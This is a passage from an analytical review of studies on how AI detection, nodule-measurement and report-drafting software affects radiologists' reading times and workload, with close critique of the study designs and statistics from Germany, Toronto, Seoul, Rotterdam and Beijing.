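*The Impact of AI-Based Detection Aid on Radiologists' Workload May Be Limited* (2023) summarises a study in which German researchers compared 50 prostate MRI readings from before the introduction of detection software with 41 from afterwards. The whole process took 17.0 minutes per case before and 18.8 after, a difference that was not statistically significant. For highly suspicious cases, the reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes.

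The radiologists' ratings of workload and stress did not change significantly. According to Gong and colleagues, the researchers used the full NASA-TLX and the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, an established anxiety questionnaire. Gong and colleagues nevertheless take the study as a sign that diagnostic AI may increase cognitive demands. This goes too far, because the increase was in the time for one group of cases, and the ratings give no clear evidence of higher workload. The ratings also don't show that workload stayed the same, since a moderate change could easily go undetected in 91 readings from one department.

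Interviews gave a less neutral picture. In a paper separate from their review of efficiency studies, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) interviewed German radiologists before and after the introduction of detection software for prostate MRI. The radiologists complained most about delays, extra steps and the software's unstable performance. *Workflow Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, Wenderott's doctoral thesis (2025), describes a radiology department where users were positive at first. The software fitted poorly into their routine and complex cases took longer, which led to workarounds and frustration.

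NASA-TLX has a frustration scale, so it could have picked up the frustration reported in interviews. Perhaps it didn't because the easy cases diluted the bad experiences, or because there were too few ratings. Interviews also encourage people to talk about problems, so they may make frustration seem more common than it is.

### Two radiologists and fifty scans

Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays*, asked for ratings after every scan instead. They work mainly in Toronto, where the Hospital for Sick Children regularly scans children with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare inherited condition that makes cancer much more likely. Each scan covers the whole body in about 40 large images. Tumours are rare and tiny, so a radiologist has to search a lot of normal anatomy.

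The AI colours suspicious regions red. Moturu and colleagues trained it on 675 scans, of which only 27 contained tumours. In cross-validation, it found 27 of 53 tumours, and in a separate test set it found six of seven. It also coloured healthy tissue red. These false-positive regions took up roughly 0.5 to 2% of each scan, at least fifty times as much as the tumours, which took up 0.01% at most. Under the accounting rule from the first section, we would expect such a tool to save little or no time.

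Two radiologists, each with three years of experience after training, read 25 scans with the overlay and then 25 different scans without it. They clicked on every spot they found suspicious and chose between no follow-up, follow-up and biopsy. The software timed each scan from when they began it until they made this choice. They did not write reports. After each scan, they answered five untimed questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a great deal"). The questions match the short wording of NASA-TLX without the item on physical demand, although Moturu and colleagues don't name the questionnaire.

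| With the overlay, compared with no overlay | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per scan | Slightly longer | Longer |
| Suspicious spots marked in 25 scans | 88, compared with 74 | 22, compared with 59 |
| Mental demand | No change described | Lower |
| Hurriedness | No change described | Higher |
| Success | No change described | Similar |
| Effort | Slightly higher | Higher |
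| Stress and irritation | Slightly lower | Lower |

The numbers of spots without the overlay are each radiologist's total minus the AI figures. Moturu and colleagues show the average times only in a chart and report no significance test for them.

Radiologist 2 marked far fewer spots with the overlay but still took longer, so marking spots can't explain the extra time. Moturu and colleagues suggest that the radiologists double-checked the AI's output, including the areas it had left unmarked. This is plausible, but the study did not record where the radiologists looked.

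The overlay may explain Radiologist 2's seemingly contradictory ratings if it turned an open-ended search into a set of red patches to inspect. This could have made the search less mentally demanding and the reader less worried about missing something, while the number of patches made the work feel more hurried and effortful. A single radiologist's average ratings can't confirm this guess.

Nobody checked whether the extra spots Radiologist 2 marked without the overlay were harmless, so Moturu and colleagues go too far in suggesting that it helped the radiologist rule out false positives. The abstract also concludes that AI assistance can improve tumour detection by reducing false negatives, but the reader study did not count missed tumours. If tumours were as rare in the reader study as in the training scans, about one of the 25 scans in each half would have contained a tumour.

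### What the design can support

Readers always used the overlay first, so practice alone could have made it look slow. The bias in the breast ultrasound study ran the other way. Tiredness would work against the practice effect, because readers did the unaided scans last.

The two halves also used different scans. Moturu and colleagues compare the radiologists' follow-up recommendations scan by scan, so both must have read the same AI set and the same unaided set. If the AI set contained more difficult scans, both radiologists would have been slower on it even if the tool had no effect or helped slightly. Their agreement that reading took longer with the overlay is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

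Even without these problems, two readers are very few. If the overlay made no difference and each radiologist were equally likely to be faster or slower with it, both would be slower one time in four. There are also ten rating comparisons (five questions for each of two readers), so a few ratings would probably change by chance.

Both readers co-authored the paper. They might have hoped that their tool works, which could have led them to report less stress with it. That hope is less likely to explain the longer times, which count against the tool.

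Practice could explain why effort and hurriedness were higher in the first half. It explains less well why stress was lower in that half, because people usually become less frustrated as they learn a task. Hart and Staveland found that frustration contributed less to workload as performance improved with training. But tedium might have raised stress in the second half, after 25 scans.

The 1-to-5 scale is a smaller weakness. Hart and Staveland warn that ratings become distorted near the ends of scales with fewer than six or seven steps, and recommend 10 to 20. A radiologist who rates an ordinary scan at 1 for hurriedness cannot report that the next one felt calmer.

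So the study gives no reliable estimate of how much time the overlay adds or saves, and it cannot show that the overlay made anyone feel rushed. Moturu and colleagues accept much of this and call their findings descriptive. The most robust result is that the ratings and reading times did not all move in the same direction. Radiologist 2 took longer and felt more hurried in the half of the study where the work felt less mentally demanding and less stressful, whether because of the overlay, the scans or the order. Averaging the five ratings would have hidden these differences.

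The two radiologists also often disagreed about what to do next. They made the same recommendation for 11 of the 25 scans with the overlay and 10 without it. Choosing at random among the three options would produce agreement on about eight. With so much disagreement, any effect of the AI on these decisions would be hard to detect.

### A better version of the study

Most of the flaws have standard remedies.

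| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Overlay always first | Counterbalance the order, after practice scans that don't count |
| Different scans in each half | Have every reader read every scan both ways, with a washout in between |
| Two readers | Recruit enough readers to measure how much they differ from one another |
| Readers are authors | Recruit radiologists who did not build the tool and don't know what the researchers expect |
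| Five steps and five questions | Use all six original scales, with 0–100 lines |
| Nobody knows which spots are tumours | Establish the truth from biopsies and later scans, and include enough tumours to count misses |
| No waiting list | Repeat the ratings in ordinary clinical sessions |

A few more readers would make the evidence much stronger. If the tool made no difference, the chance that all eight of eight radiologists would be slower with it is 1 in 256, compared with 1 in 4 for two out of two. The researchers should also publish each reader's times, because an average could hide a split like the one between juniors and seniors in the liver CT study.

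The questionnaire should not take up too much of the session. Hart and Staveland report that the six ratings take less than a minute. If each radiologist reads 50 scans twice, completing them after every scan could take up to 100 minutes. Completing them after every block of five scans would take no more than 20 minutes and interrupt the reading less often. But a block can mix easy and difficult scans, and people remember the last one best.

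Ordinary clinical sessions are the most important place to test whether readers feel rushed. Moturu and colleagues mention no deadline or queue in their experiment, so any pressure would have to come from the task or from the radiologists themselves. In a hospital, a radiologist who spends an extra minute on the overlay's red patches knows that other patients are waiting. In any study, readers will know when they are using the overlay, so their expectations will always be more likely to affect their ratings than their reading times.

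### Other ways to measure load and disruption

The Paas scale, which comes from research on learning, asks a single question about mental effort instead of the six in the NASA-TLX. It is quick enough to use after every scan, but it doesn't show why a score rose. Single overall ratings also seem to vary more between people. In Hart and Staveland's experiments, overall workload ratings generally varied more than weighted NASA-TLX scores did.

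Usability questionnaires such as the System Usability Scale measure how easy software is to use, which is related to workload, but easy software can still create a lot of work. In a simulated transfusion study that Gong and colleagues review, clinicians gave a decision aid 82.5 out of 100 for usability, but their workload score was only about seven points lower than with paper (57.1 against 64.5).

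Researchers can also count interruptions, which both kinds of questionnaire can miss. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that growing numbers of urgent scans interrupt radiologists' work and add to their stress. An observer can count phone calls, alerts and switches between programs, and some of this information can also come from the hospital's audit log, a time-stamped record of users' actions. But researchers have to decide what counts as an interruption, and a count treats a two-second glance at an alert the same as a long search.

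In *Cognitive Load*, Ghodasara, a neuroradiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, describes being on call when software flagged a scan for a possible blockage in a large brain artery. The software did not show where the blockage might be. Ghodasara searched for about five more minutes, found nothing and carried on without knowing whether the software was wrong or a blockage had been missed. An audit log would probably show one alert and one long reading, but not the lingering doubt, which may well have made the next few scans harder to read.

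Ghodasara also describes the reverse case, in which software that drafts the concluding section of a report may not save time but leaves Ghodasara less drained by the end of the day. Ghodasara suggests testing any tool by asking radiologists after six months whether they still want to use it. Their answers could reveal a burden that nobody thought to ask about, though people also keep tools out of habit.

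Direct observation gives more context than a log. An observer can see a radiologist open a second system, copy a measurement by hand or switch the AI off, which are the kinds of workaround Wenderott describes. But observation is expensive, and people may work differently while someone is watching. An observer can't see how rushed a radiologist feels, either.

The easiest method is to ask clinicians how long the work took. In Myronenko, Yang and colleagues' *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), a paper on an Nvidia model that interprets CT scans and drafts reports, expert radiologists said they took an average of 26 minutes to interpret a scan and write the report without AI, and 13 minutes with it. The claimed 50% reduction is based on these self-reports, which is easy to miss, although the abstract does say "reported" time and calls the study preliminary.

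A halving is possible, because a tool that drafts the whole report could save a lot of time. But people who find a task easier may remember it as shorter, and people who like a tool may give it a favourable estimate. For Radiologist 2 in the MRI study, the scans with the overlay felt less mentally demanding but took longer. Myronenko and colleagues could test their figures by timing a sample of the same readings. If the estimates were accurate both with and without AI, they would be a reasonable substitute for timing elsewhere. If radiologists underestimated only the AI readings, part of the 13-minute saving would not be real.

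### Which instruments have been tested

These questionnaires were not designed for radiology. Hart and Staveland ran their validation study with six men doing thirteen laboratory tasks, such as tracking a moving target and mental arithmetic. Of the 550 studies in Hart's survey, 4% concerned the medical profession. NASA-TLX has a good general record, but that is not enough to call it validated for reading scans with AI.

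| Instrument | Status |
|---|---|
| NASA-TLX with all six scales | Validated for workload in general; the raw score is an acceptable alternative |
| Paas scale | Gong and colleagues accept it as a validated measure of cognitive workload |
| System Usability Scale | An established measure of software, not of workload |
| State-Trait Anxiety Inventory | An established measure of anxiety, not of workload |
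| Moturu and colleagues' five questions | Home-made version of NASA-TLX |
| Ghodasara's six-month question | Home-made and untested |
| Self-estimated time | Home-made; easy to check against a timer |

Changing a validated questionnaire can be sensible, but Hart says researchers then have to establish the new version's validity and reliability again. Dropping physical demand seems harmless for a radiologist at a desk. It is a stranger choice in *Immersive Virtual Reality for 3D Cephalometric Landmarking Across Low-Dose and Ultra-Low-Dose CBCT* (2026), which compared a virtual-reality headset with a conventional screen, because a headset could well be more tiring. The radiologists in that study did at least rate the other five scales from 0 to 20, which gives many more steps than a 1-to-5 scale.

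Gong and colleagues found only three studies of workload with imaging AI that met their criteria. The prostate MRI study used the full questionnaire. A study of radiology trainees used a shortened version, but its published results don't include the scores. In a Zambian study, twelve trainees gave an average rating of 1.86 on a seven-point scale. Gong and colleagues list this scale as NASA-TLX in one place and as a custom measure in another. They rate the evidence on imaging AI and workload as very low certainty. The evidence is better for AI note-takers, whose users mostly report a lighter load, but those users are mainly volunteers, and writing notes is a different task from searching images.

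## Lung nodule software on chest CT: a trial in Seoul and records from Rotterdam and Beijing

In three studies from 2026, radiologists used AI software that marks and measures lung nodules on chest CT during their ordinary work. In Seoul, readings took about as long with the software as without it. In Rotterdam, reporting was 15% faster after the hospital adopted it. In Beijing, the main result was a slowdown of almost a minute per scan, although one of the two hospitals ended up much faster. The results differ partly because the researchers used different methods to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

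### Seoul: assigning patients at random

*Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Seoul National University Hospital. The trial included 911 people without symptoms who had booked a health check-up that included a low-dose chest CT. It randomly assigned 447 of them to a reading with AI and 464 to a reading without it.

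Ten thoracic radiologists with one to 25 years of experience after specialist training read the scans. The software was Aview Lung Nodule CAD from Coreline Soft (Yee, *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*). It detected, classified and measured nodules, and the results appeared in the PACS. The radiologists reported only nodules of at least 4 mm.

| | Without AI | With AI | P-value |
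|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 172 s | 187 s | 0.23 |
| People with any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% | 0.002 |
| People with a Lung-RADS 3 or 4 nodule | 10.3% | 16.9% | 0.03 |
| People advised to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% | 0.04 |
| Lung cancers after about seven months | 0 | 0 | |

Lung-RADS is an American scale for nodules in lung cancer screening. Categories 3 and 4 call for further checks sooner than the usual yearly scan.

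Random assignment makes the two groups of patients alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Both groups came through the department in the same months, so a busy fortnight or a software update would have affected both. Unlike in a reader study, the two conditions involve different patients, which makes the comparison less precise.

The p-value of 0.23 for reading time implies a confidence interval from roughly 10 seconds faster with AI to 40 seconds slower. The trial therefore doesn't show that the software slows radiologists down, but it makes a large saving unlikely. In Yacoub and colleagues' earlier randomised study, AI saved 93 seconds per scan (Imaging Technology News, 2022), or 22% of an unaided reading time of about seven minutes. A 22% saving in Seoul would have been 38 seconds, well outside the interval.

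Most of the percentages in the table don't correspond to a whole number of people (52.9% of 447 is 236.5), so they are probably estimates from a statistical model. The model also seems to allow for differences between the ten radiologists, because the published p-value for the difference in nodules is 0.002, and it would be less than one in a million if the 911 readings were independent. The software probably changed some radiologists' reports much more than others'.

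The trial was also open-label, so the radiologists knew which scans came with AI. After weeks of seeing the AI's marks, they could have started looking harder for small nodules on the unaided scans too. If so, the true effect on detection would be larger than the table suggests, and the unaided readings would be slower than they used to be.

### Is equal time with more nodules a gain?

The radiologists reported nodules in over 60% more people and took about the same time. This could be seen as a gain in productivity, because they did more in three minutes than before. The extra nodules may explain why the software didn't save time, because radiologists have to describe them and consider follow-up.

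With AI, about 20 more people in every hundred had a nodule to report. If each of them took an extra 30 seconds, the average reading would lengthen by about six seconds. If each took an extra 74 seconds, the added nodules would account for the whole 15-second difference. So the software may have saved radiologists some time on searching and measuring, which they then spent reporting what it had found.

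Other evidence is mixed. In the hospital chest X-ray study described earlier, reading times rose with the AI's abnormality score, and *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* reports that they rose more steeply when radiologists could see the AI's results. But a review, *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, describes a reader study in which the share of nodules or scans that readers put in Lung-RADS 3 or 4 rose from 53% to 66% with AI, while the median reading time fell from 160 to 86 seconds. Extra findings evidently don't have to lengthen reading in a laboratory, where readers have no patient to recall. Hwang and colleagues think radiologists may examine AI marks more closely when the marks directly affect a patient's care. They also blame the difficulty of fitting AI into older hospital systems.

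Whether the extra nodules are worth finding depends on how many are cancers. Yee's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a reader study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity by 24.3% without meaningfully raising false positives. Researchers can calculate such figures when they know which patients had cancer. The Seoul trial had no cancers to detect, at least in the first seven months.

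Most nodules are harmless even in people at high risk. Ewals and colleagues cite the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial in people with a history of smoking. About 24% of the screening results were positive and 96.4% of these were benign, yet screening cut lung cancer deaths by 20%. Many false alarms can therefore be acceptable when enough of the people screened have cancer. In Seoul, roughly 120 people in the two groups had a Lung-RADS 3 or 4 nodule. At the American rate, about four of them would have had cancer. None was found to have it within seven months, which suggests that cancer is rarer among people who book their own check-ups, though a slow-growing tumour could easily take longer to detect.

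For every 1,000 people screened, radiologists with AI would recommend about 79 more follow-up scans. Each scan takes scanner and technologist time and exposes the patient to more radiation. RSNA's *AI estimates lung cancer risk* lists unnecessary follow-up procedures, anxiety and expense among the consequences of false positives in early screening trials.

Follow-up scans also take radiologists' time, which the trial did not measure. If everyone had the recommended scan and it took as long to read as the first one, the total reading time per person would be about 185 seconds without AI (172 plus 7.4% of 172) and 216 seconds with it. The gap would grow from 15 seconds to 31, not counting time spent treating or reassuring patients.

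The software might work better for pre-screening, where radiologists read only the scans that the AI marks as positive. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a simulation that compared three ways of using AI on low-dose scans. Only pre-screening cut both the average reading time (from 164 to 143 seconds) and the share of people recalled (from 22.1% to 20.8%). The simulation came from the same Seoul hospital as the trial, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). The risk of pre-screening is that no radiologist sees a cancer that the AI misses.

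### Rotterdam: the year before and the year after

Jasika Paramasamy and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, writing in *Radiology* in September 2026, compared 19,190 chest CT scans from the year before the hospital adopted a nodule program, Veye Lung Nodules, with 20,133 from a year afterwards. Median reporting time fell from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, this was measured from when someone first opened the scan in the PACS until a radiologist authorised the final report.

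AuntMinnie and Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, give these changes for parts of the sample:

| Scans | Change in median reporting time |
|---|---|
| All | −14.6% (21.3 to 18.2 minutes) |
| ECG-gated chest scans | −41.1% (28.5 to 16.8 minutes) |
| Referrals from lung specialists | −20% (21.9 to 17.6 minutes) |
| Referrals from thoracic oncology | −19% (22.0 to 17.8 minutes) |
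| Read by thoracic radiologists | −25.0% |
| Read by general radiologists | −2.6% |
| Emergency department | +7.1% |

The conclusion that the software caused these changes assumes that the second year would otherwise have looked like the first. But hospitals hire people, revise report templates, upgrade their viewing software and scan different patients. The scans come from a 33-month period between September 2021 and May 2024, so the two years leave about nine months unaccounted for, and a longer gap between them would have allowed more time for other changes. If the first year began in September 2021, it also included a pandemic winter, when more scans than usual may have shown pneumonia.

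The study had no comparison group, but the general radiologists can serve as a rough one. A department-wide improvement, such as a faster computer system, would have helped them too, but they sped up by only 2.6%, so it is a less likely explanation for the rest of the fall. A change among the thoracic radiologists alone, such as a new template or a different division of work, remains possible. Paramasamy and colleagues suggest that radiologists familiar with the software and its place in the workflow gained more from it, and they acknowledge that its use probably varied.

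The rise in the emergency department fits the accounting rule. Emergency doctors usually order a chest CT to look for a clot, an injury or an infection, so the software had no long nodule search to shorten, and each nodule it marked was one more thing to check. The rise could also have come from a busier department, with more interruptions between opening a scan and signing the report.

McKee describes a smaller pilot at a community practice that compared scans read with and without nodule software within the same 90 days, which avoids the problem of a hospital changing over time. McKee reports an average reading time of 13.0 minutes for 1,192 chest scans without the software and 12.2 minutes for 738 scans with it. McKee calls the difference statistically significant, though a simple comparison of the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.1. Even if the difference is real, 48 seconds is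 about a quarter of the time saved in Rotterdam.

### Could nodule software cut 12 minutes from a heart scan?

ECG-gated scans had the largest fall in reporting time, almost 12 minutes. In these scans, the scanner times its images to the heartbeat so that the heart and aorta don't blur. Doctors usually order them because of a heart or aortic problem rather than to look for nodules.

An earlier experiment suggests how much time nodule software could save at best. Hempel, Engbersen and colleagues (2022), in *Higher agreement between readers with deep learning CAD software*, had two radiologists assess 50 chest scans of patients with nodules, with and without AI. Members of the team worked for Aidence, which makes Veye Lung Nodules. With AI, the average time per case fell from 226 to 151 seconds for one reader and from 321 to 184 for the other, savings of 1.3 and 2.3 minutes.

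Even if the software had removed all of the slower reader's work on nodules, it would have saved only 5.3 minutes, less than half the fall in reporting time for gated scans in Rotterdam. That 41% fall is close to the slower reader's 43% in the experiment, but the 41% applies to the whole report and the 43% only to the nodule assessment.

It is more plausible that something else changed for gated scans. Radiologists may have kept these scans open while someone else measured the heart or the aorta, and a change to that arrangement could shorten the logged time without anyone reading faster. The hospital might also have started to use gating for simpler scans, or given the reports to a different group of radiologists. The largest result among many subgroups also deserves suspicion because chance helps to make it the largest.

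The overall fall of 3.1 minutes is also larger than either saving in the experiment. A fall that large is possible because many of the Rotterdam patients came back for repeat scans (the average was two per patient). The software compares a nodule's volume with its volume on an earlier scan and estimates how fast it is growing, which is tedious to do by hand. An experiment with single scans would miss this saving. Interruptions could also exaggerate the gain. If phone calls take up a third of the time that a scan is open, cutting the work by one minute shortens the logged time by about a minute and a half.

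Paramasamy and colleagues estimate that the saving amounts to about half a full-time radiologist a year. Multiplying 3.1 minutes by 21,000 scans gives about 1,085 hours, so their estimate is reasonable if the logged time was spent working. They describe the logs as only an indirect measure of working time, and they did not measure scan complexity or diagnostic accuracy. The reports could therefore have become shorter or less thorough in the second year without the study detecting it.

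Neither AuntMinnie nor Hall mentions who funded the study or whether the researchers had ties to DeepHealth, which sells the software. Erasmus MC has a long-term collaboration with the AI company Qure.ai that includes a study of lung nodules found by chance, according to RAD Magazine's *Erasmus MC rolls out AI-powered chest x-ray tools*. Qure.ai didn't make the software that Paramasamy and colleagues tested.

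### Beijing: using other scans as the comparison

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did have a comparison group in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*. They collected 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals, Anzhen and Tsinghua Changgung. The abstract describes them all as chest CT reports, but only 78,701 are. The others are mostly for head and abdominal scans, for which the nodule software is no use.

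In both hospitals, a junior radiologist drafts the report and a senior radiologist reviews it. Liu and colleagues measured the time from loading the images to when the junior radiologist clicked "Submit", so their figures leave out the review. They dropped times under 30 seconds or over 40 minutes, about 5% of the total, and kept only reports by 74 radiologists who had worked both before and after the software arrived. One of the researchers' affiliations is Sophmind Technology, a Beijing company that is not one of the software's makers, and they declare no conflicts of interest.

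The method, difference-in-differences, uses the other scans to estimate what would have happened to chest scans without AI:

*effect of AI = (chest time after − chest time before) − (other scans' time after − other scans' time before)*

If a new computer system made everyone a minute faster, both brackets would fall by a minute and the effect would be zero. These are the paper's times in minutes, which Liu and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' sex, rank and experience:

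| | Chest before | Chest after | Other before | Other after | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changgung, first year | 6.09 | 7.18 | 7.70 | 7.90 | 1.09 − 0.20 = +0.89 |
| Anzhen, first year | 9.22 | 8.46 | 7.36 | 7.30 | −0.76 + 0.06 = −0.70 |
| Anzhen, second year | 9.22 | 6.63 | 7.36 | 7.39 | −2.59 − 0.03 = −2.62 |
| Both hospitals together | 6.79 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.51 | 0.79 + 0.07 = +0.86 |

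The published regression effects are almost identical (+0.90, −0.70, −2.66 and +0.86). The Changgung slowdown is not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.28 minutes faster to 2.08 minutes slower.

The calculation is right only if chest times and other times would have changed by the same number of minutes without AI, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Liu and colleagues ran the usual test, checking that the two had moved together before the software arrived. At Anzhen, this check covers only nine months, from the start of the data in April 2018 to the software's arrival in January 2019. It also can't show that the trends would have stayed parallel afterwards.

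Liu and colleagues excluded January to August 2020 because of the pandemic, so Anzhen's second-year figure must come from scans after that. Chest scans rose from 25% of Anzhen's reports before the software to 46% afterwards. If the extra scans were mostly quick checks for infection, the average chest time would have fallen even without AI. Liu and colleagues describe the mix of body parts as largely consistent, which is roughly true for the two hospitals combined (chest scans were 41% of reports before and 44% after) but not for Anzhen.

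### Why the pooled result has the wrong sign

The pooled figure of +0.86 minutes is odd, because a weighted average of the two hospitals' effects would be a saving of about 0.8 minutes. Over the whole period after adoption, Anzhen got 1.37 minutes faster and Changgung got 0.90 minutes slower, and Anzhen supplied three-quarters of the chest reports.

The reason is that the pooled calculation compares different mixtures of hospitals. Anzhen's chest reports took much longer to begin with, and they made up 20.6% of chest reports before the software and 75.0% after it, mainly because Anzhen adopted the software two and a half years earlier. Suppose that the software had no effect and every kind of report took exactly as long as before:

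- The average chest time before would be 20.6% of 9.22 plus 79.4% of 6.09, or 6.73 minutes.
- The average chest time after would be 75.0% of 9.22 plus 25.0% of 6.09, or 8.44 minutes.
- The other scans would go from 7.56 to 7.46 minutes, by the same method.

The pooled method would then show a 1.8-minute slowdown for radiologists even if the software had no effect. The published slowdown is about 0.9 minutes smaller, which is consistent with the software saving time on average across the two hospitals.

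Liu and colleagues adjusted for differences between the hospitals, but they assumed each hospital was equally slow or fast for all scans. Before the software arrived, chest reports took 1.9 minutes longer than other reports at Anzhen and 1.6 minutes less at Changgung. The study's estimate that nodule software slows radiologists down by 0.86 minutes is therefore an artefact. Adjusting separately for chest and other scans at each hospital would solve the problem. Liu and colleagues warn that the pooled figure hides large differences, though they attribute these to the hospitals' different timelines.

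The results also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Liu, Wu and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Report Drafting Efficiency* (2026), Anzhen was 0.39 minutes slower in its first year with AI. In the published version it was 0.70 minutes faster. Both intervals excluded zero. The first version used all 195,020 reports, including those with very short and very long times. The pooled interval is almost five times wider in the published version, probably because that analysis accounts for each radiologist having written many reports. Because the first-year result changed sign with the method, it is weak evidence in either direction. Anzhen's later saving appeared in both versions, but grew from 1.5 minutes to 2.7.

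### Do radiologists get faster with practice?

Liu and colleagues attribute their results to learning. Radiologists check the AI's output carefully at first, which takes time, and later trust it and stop repeating its work. The continued improvement at Anzhen and the slow start at Changgung both fit this explanation.

The evidence for a slow start is weaker than it appears, because Changgung's "first year" covers at most seven months. The software arrived in June 2021, Liu and colleagues excluded the months through August, and the data end in March 2022 (the abstract says 2023). The published version shows no slow start at Anzhen. Liu and colleagues suggest that Anzhen's more senior radiologists adapted faster, but they found no significant difference in the effect of AI between junior and senior radiologists.

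If the learning explanation is right, Changgung would later speed up as Anzhen did, which data from 2022 and 2023 could test. In an earlier survey, radiologists at the two hospitals rated the software 4.6 out of 5 for improving efficiency. This is less helpful because the rating is hard to reconcile with Changgung's times and may show only that they liked using the software.

An American study also links time savings to practice with the software. *AI-Assisted Decision Support and Radiologist Efficiency in CT Lung Cancer Screening* (Munavar Ali, Moriarity and Charron, 2026) compared dictation times in the months before and after an urban health system adopted lung screening software. The drop in median time ranged from about 9% to over 70% across radiologists. Those who read more scans with the software and those who had completed formal training saved more time. But the radiologists weren't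 randomly assigned to training, and keen users may have signed up for it.

Munavar Ali and colleagues also found that disagreeing with the AI took longer, because the radiologist had to fill in extra documentation. Agreement was 88% overall and over 90% among trained radiologists, so part of the time saved may come from agreeing more often. This is fine if the AI is right, but the extra documentation gives a busy radiologist a reason to accept a doubtful result. "Learning" could mean becoming skilled with the tool or no longer checking it, and reading times alone can't distinguish the two.

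### What could explain the disagreement

The three studies differ in almost everything except the type of software.

| | Seoul | Rotterdam | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Reading one scan | Opening the scan to final authorisation | Loading the images to submitting the draft |
| Typical time without AI | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 6 minutes (Changgung), 9 (Anzhen) |
| Comparison | Other patients in the same months, at random | The year before | Other CT scans by the same radiologists |
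| Patients | Healthy people at a check-up | All chest scans, many of them repeats | Patients of two large city hospitals |
| Change with AI | +15 seconds, not significant | −3.1 minutes | +0.9 minutes, not significant (Changgung); −0.7, then −2.7 minutes (Anzhen) |

The recorded times alone differ too much for a direct comparison. The median saving in Rotterdam, 186 seconds, is longer than an entire unaided reading in Seoul. The Seoul radiologists were also fast by general standards. In a survey, *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals*, 78% of respondents estimated that a lung screening report takes them 5 to 15 minutes. Some may have overestimated, or included work that the Seoul trial didn't time.

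The savings also appear where the work was already slow. Seoul and Changgung had the shortest times and saved nothing, while Anzhen and Rotterdam had the longest and saved the most. One explanation is that software can save little time on a three-minute reading. Another is regression to the mean. A hospital that is unusually slow one year tends to be closer to average the next, with or without AI, and a before-and-after comparison counts this change as a saving. Difference-in-differences has the same weakness if only the chest times were unusually slow. Random assignment avoids this problem, which is the main reason to give the Seoul result more weight than a study of 911 patients might otherwise get.

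The radiologists' tasks differed too. In a check-up, the radiologist looks for small nodules in healthy lungs, and AI that finds more of them gives the radiologist more to report. In a cancer patient's repeat scan, the radiologist already knows about the nodules and has to measure whether they have grown, and software can do much of that measuring. This could explain why scans referred by lung specialists and oncologists in Rotterdam had above-average time savings, and it is the best argument that some of the Rotterdam saving is real.

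The effect of integration is harder to judge. The Seoul software showed its results inside the PACS, but Hwang and colleagues thought that poor integration had added time. The Beijing programs also produced report text, which should have saved typing, but only one hospital got faster. The Seoul trial lasted less than four months, which may have been too short if radiologists need a year or more to benefit.

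A hospital could separate most of these explanations by hiding the AI's marks on a randomly chosen tenth of its scans for a year or two. This would combine the long follow-up of the Rotterdam and Beijing studies with the random assignment of the Seoul trial. If gated heart scans took no longer with the marks hidden, the software could not have caused the 41% fall.

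## AI-drafted radiology reports

Drafting software writes a first version of the report, whereas nodule software helps radiologists find and measure nodules. Langlotz used a published 15% gain for plain X-rays to estimate the benefit of drafting. That figure probably comes from a 2025 study at Northwestern Medicine, a network of 12 hospitals in the Chicago area.

### From composing to checking

Many radiologists dictate reports into a template that describes a normal scan and change whatever doesn't apply. With AI drafting, the template is already filled in. This can save the seconds spent dictating, moving between fields and correcting speech recognition errors. It shouldn't reduce the work of examining the images, and it adds some new work. The radiologist has to compare each statement in the draft with the images and rewrite the wrong ones. They also have to notice what the draft leaves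 out, which is harder because nothing on the screen points to it.

An eye-tracking experiment at University Hospital Aachen helps separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by using a template. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), two medical students and six residents reported 35 bedside chest X-rays in three ways, at least two weeks apart. They wrote free text, filled in a form with eight graded findings, or corrected the same form after an AI had filled it in. The researchers calculated the average time per X-ray from the total session time.

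| | Free text | Empty form | Form filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time with eyes fixed on the report | 11 s | 5 s | 4 s |
| Rapid eye movements over the X-ray | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with an expert panel (1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The form alone saved 51 seconds and the AI saved another 12, though the AI's extra saving was not statistically significant for the four more experienced readers. A study that compared only the first and last columns would have attributed all 63 seconds to the AI. The Singapore chest X-ray study described earlier has this problem, because its radiologists switched to AI and to a structured report at the same time.

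The baseline may also have been slow. The readers wrote their free text with the help of keyboard shortcuts, so they seem to have typed it, whereas most radiologists dictate. The form cut the time they spent looking at the report by 6.6 seconds and at the X-ray by 6.9 seconds, together only about a quarter of the 51 seconds saved. Much of the rest presumably came from less typing and less looking at the keyboard.

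With the form, readers looked less at both the report and the X-ray, but the drop was proportionally larger for the report, so a greater share of their attention went to the X-ray. This shift happened mainly among the novices. The experienced readers already concentrated on the image. Having AI fill in the form did not significantly change any gaze measure compared with the empty form.

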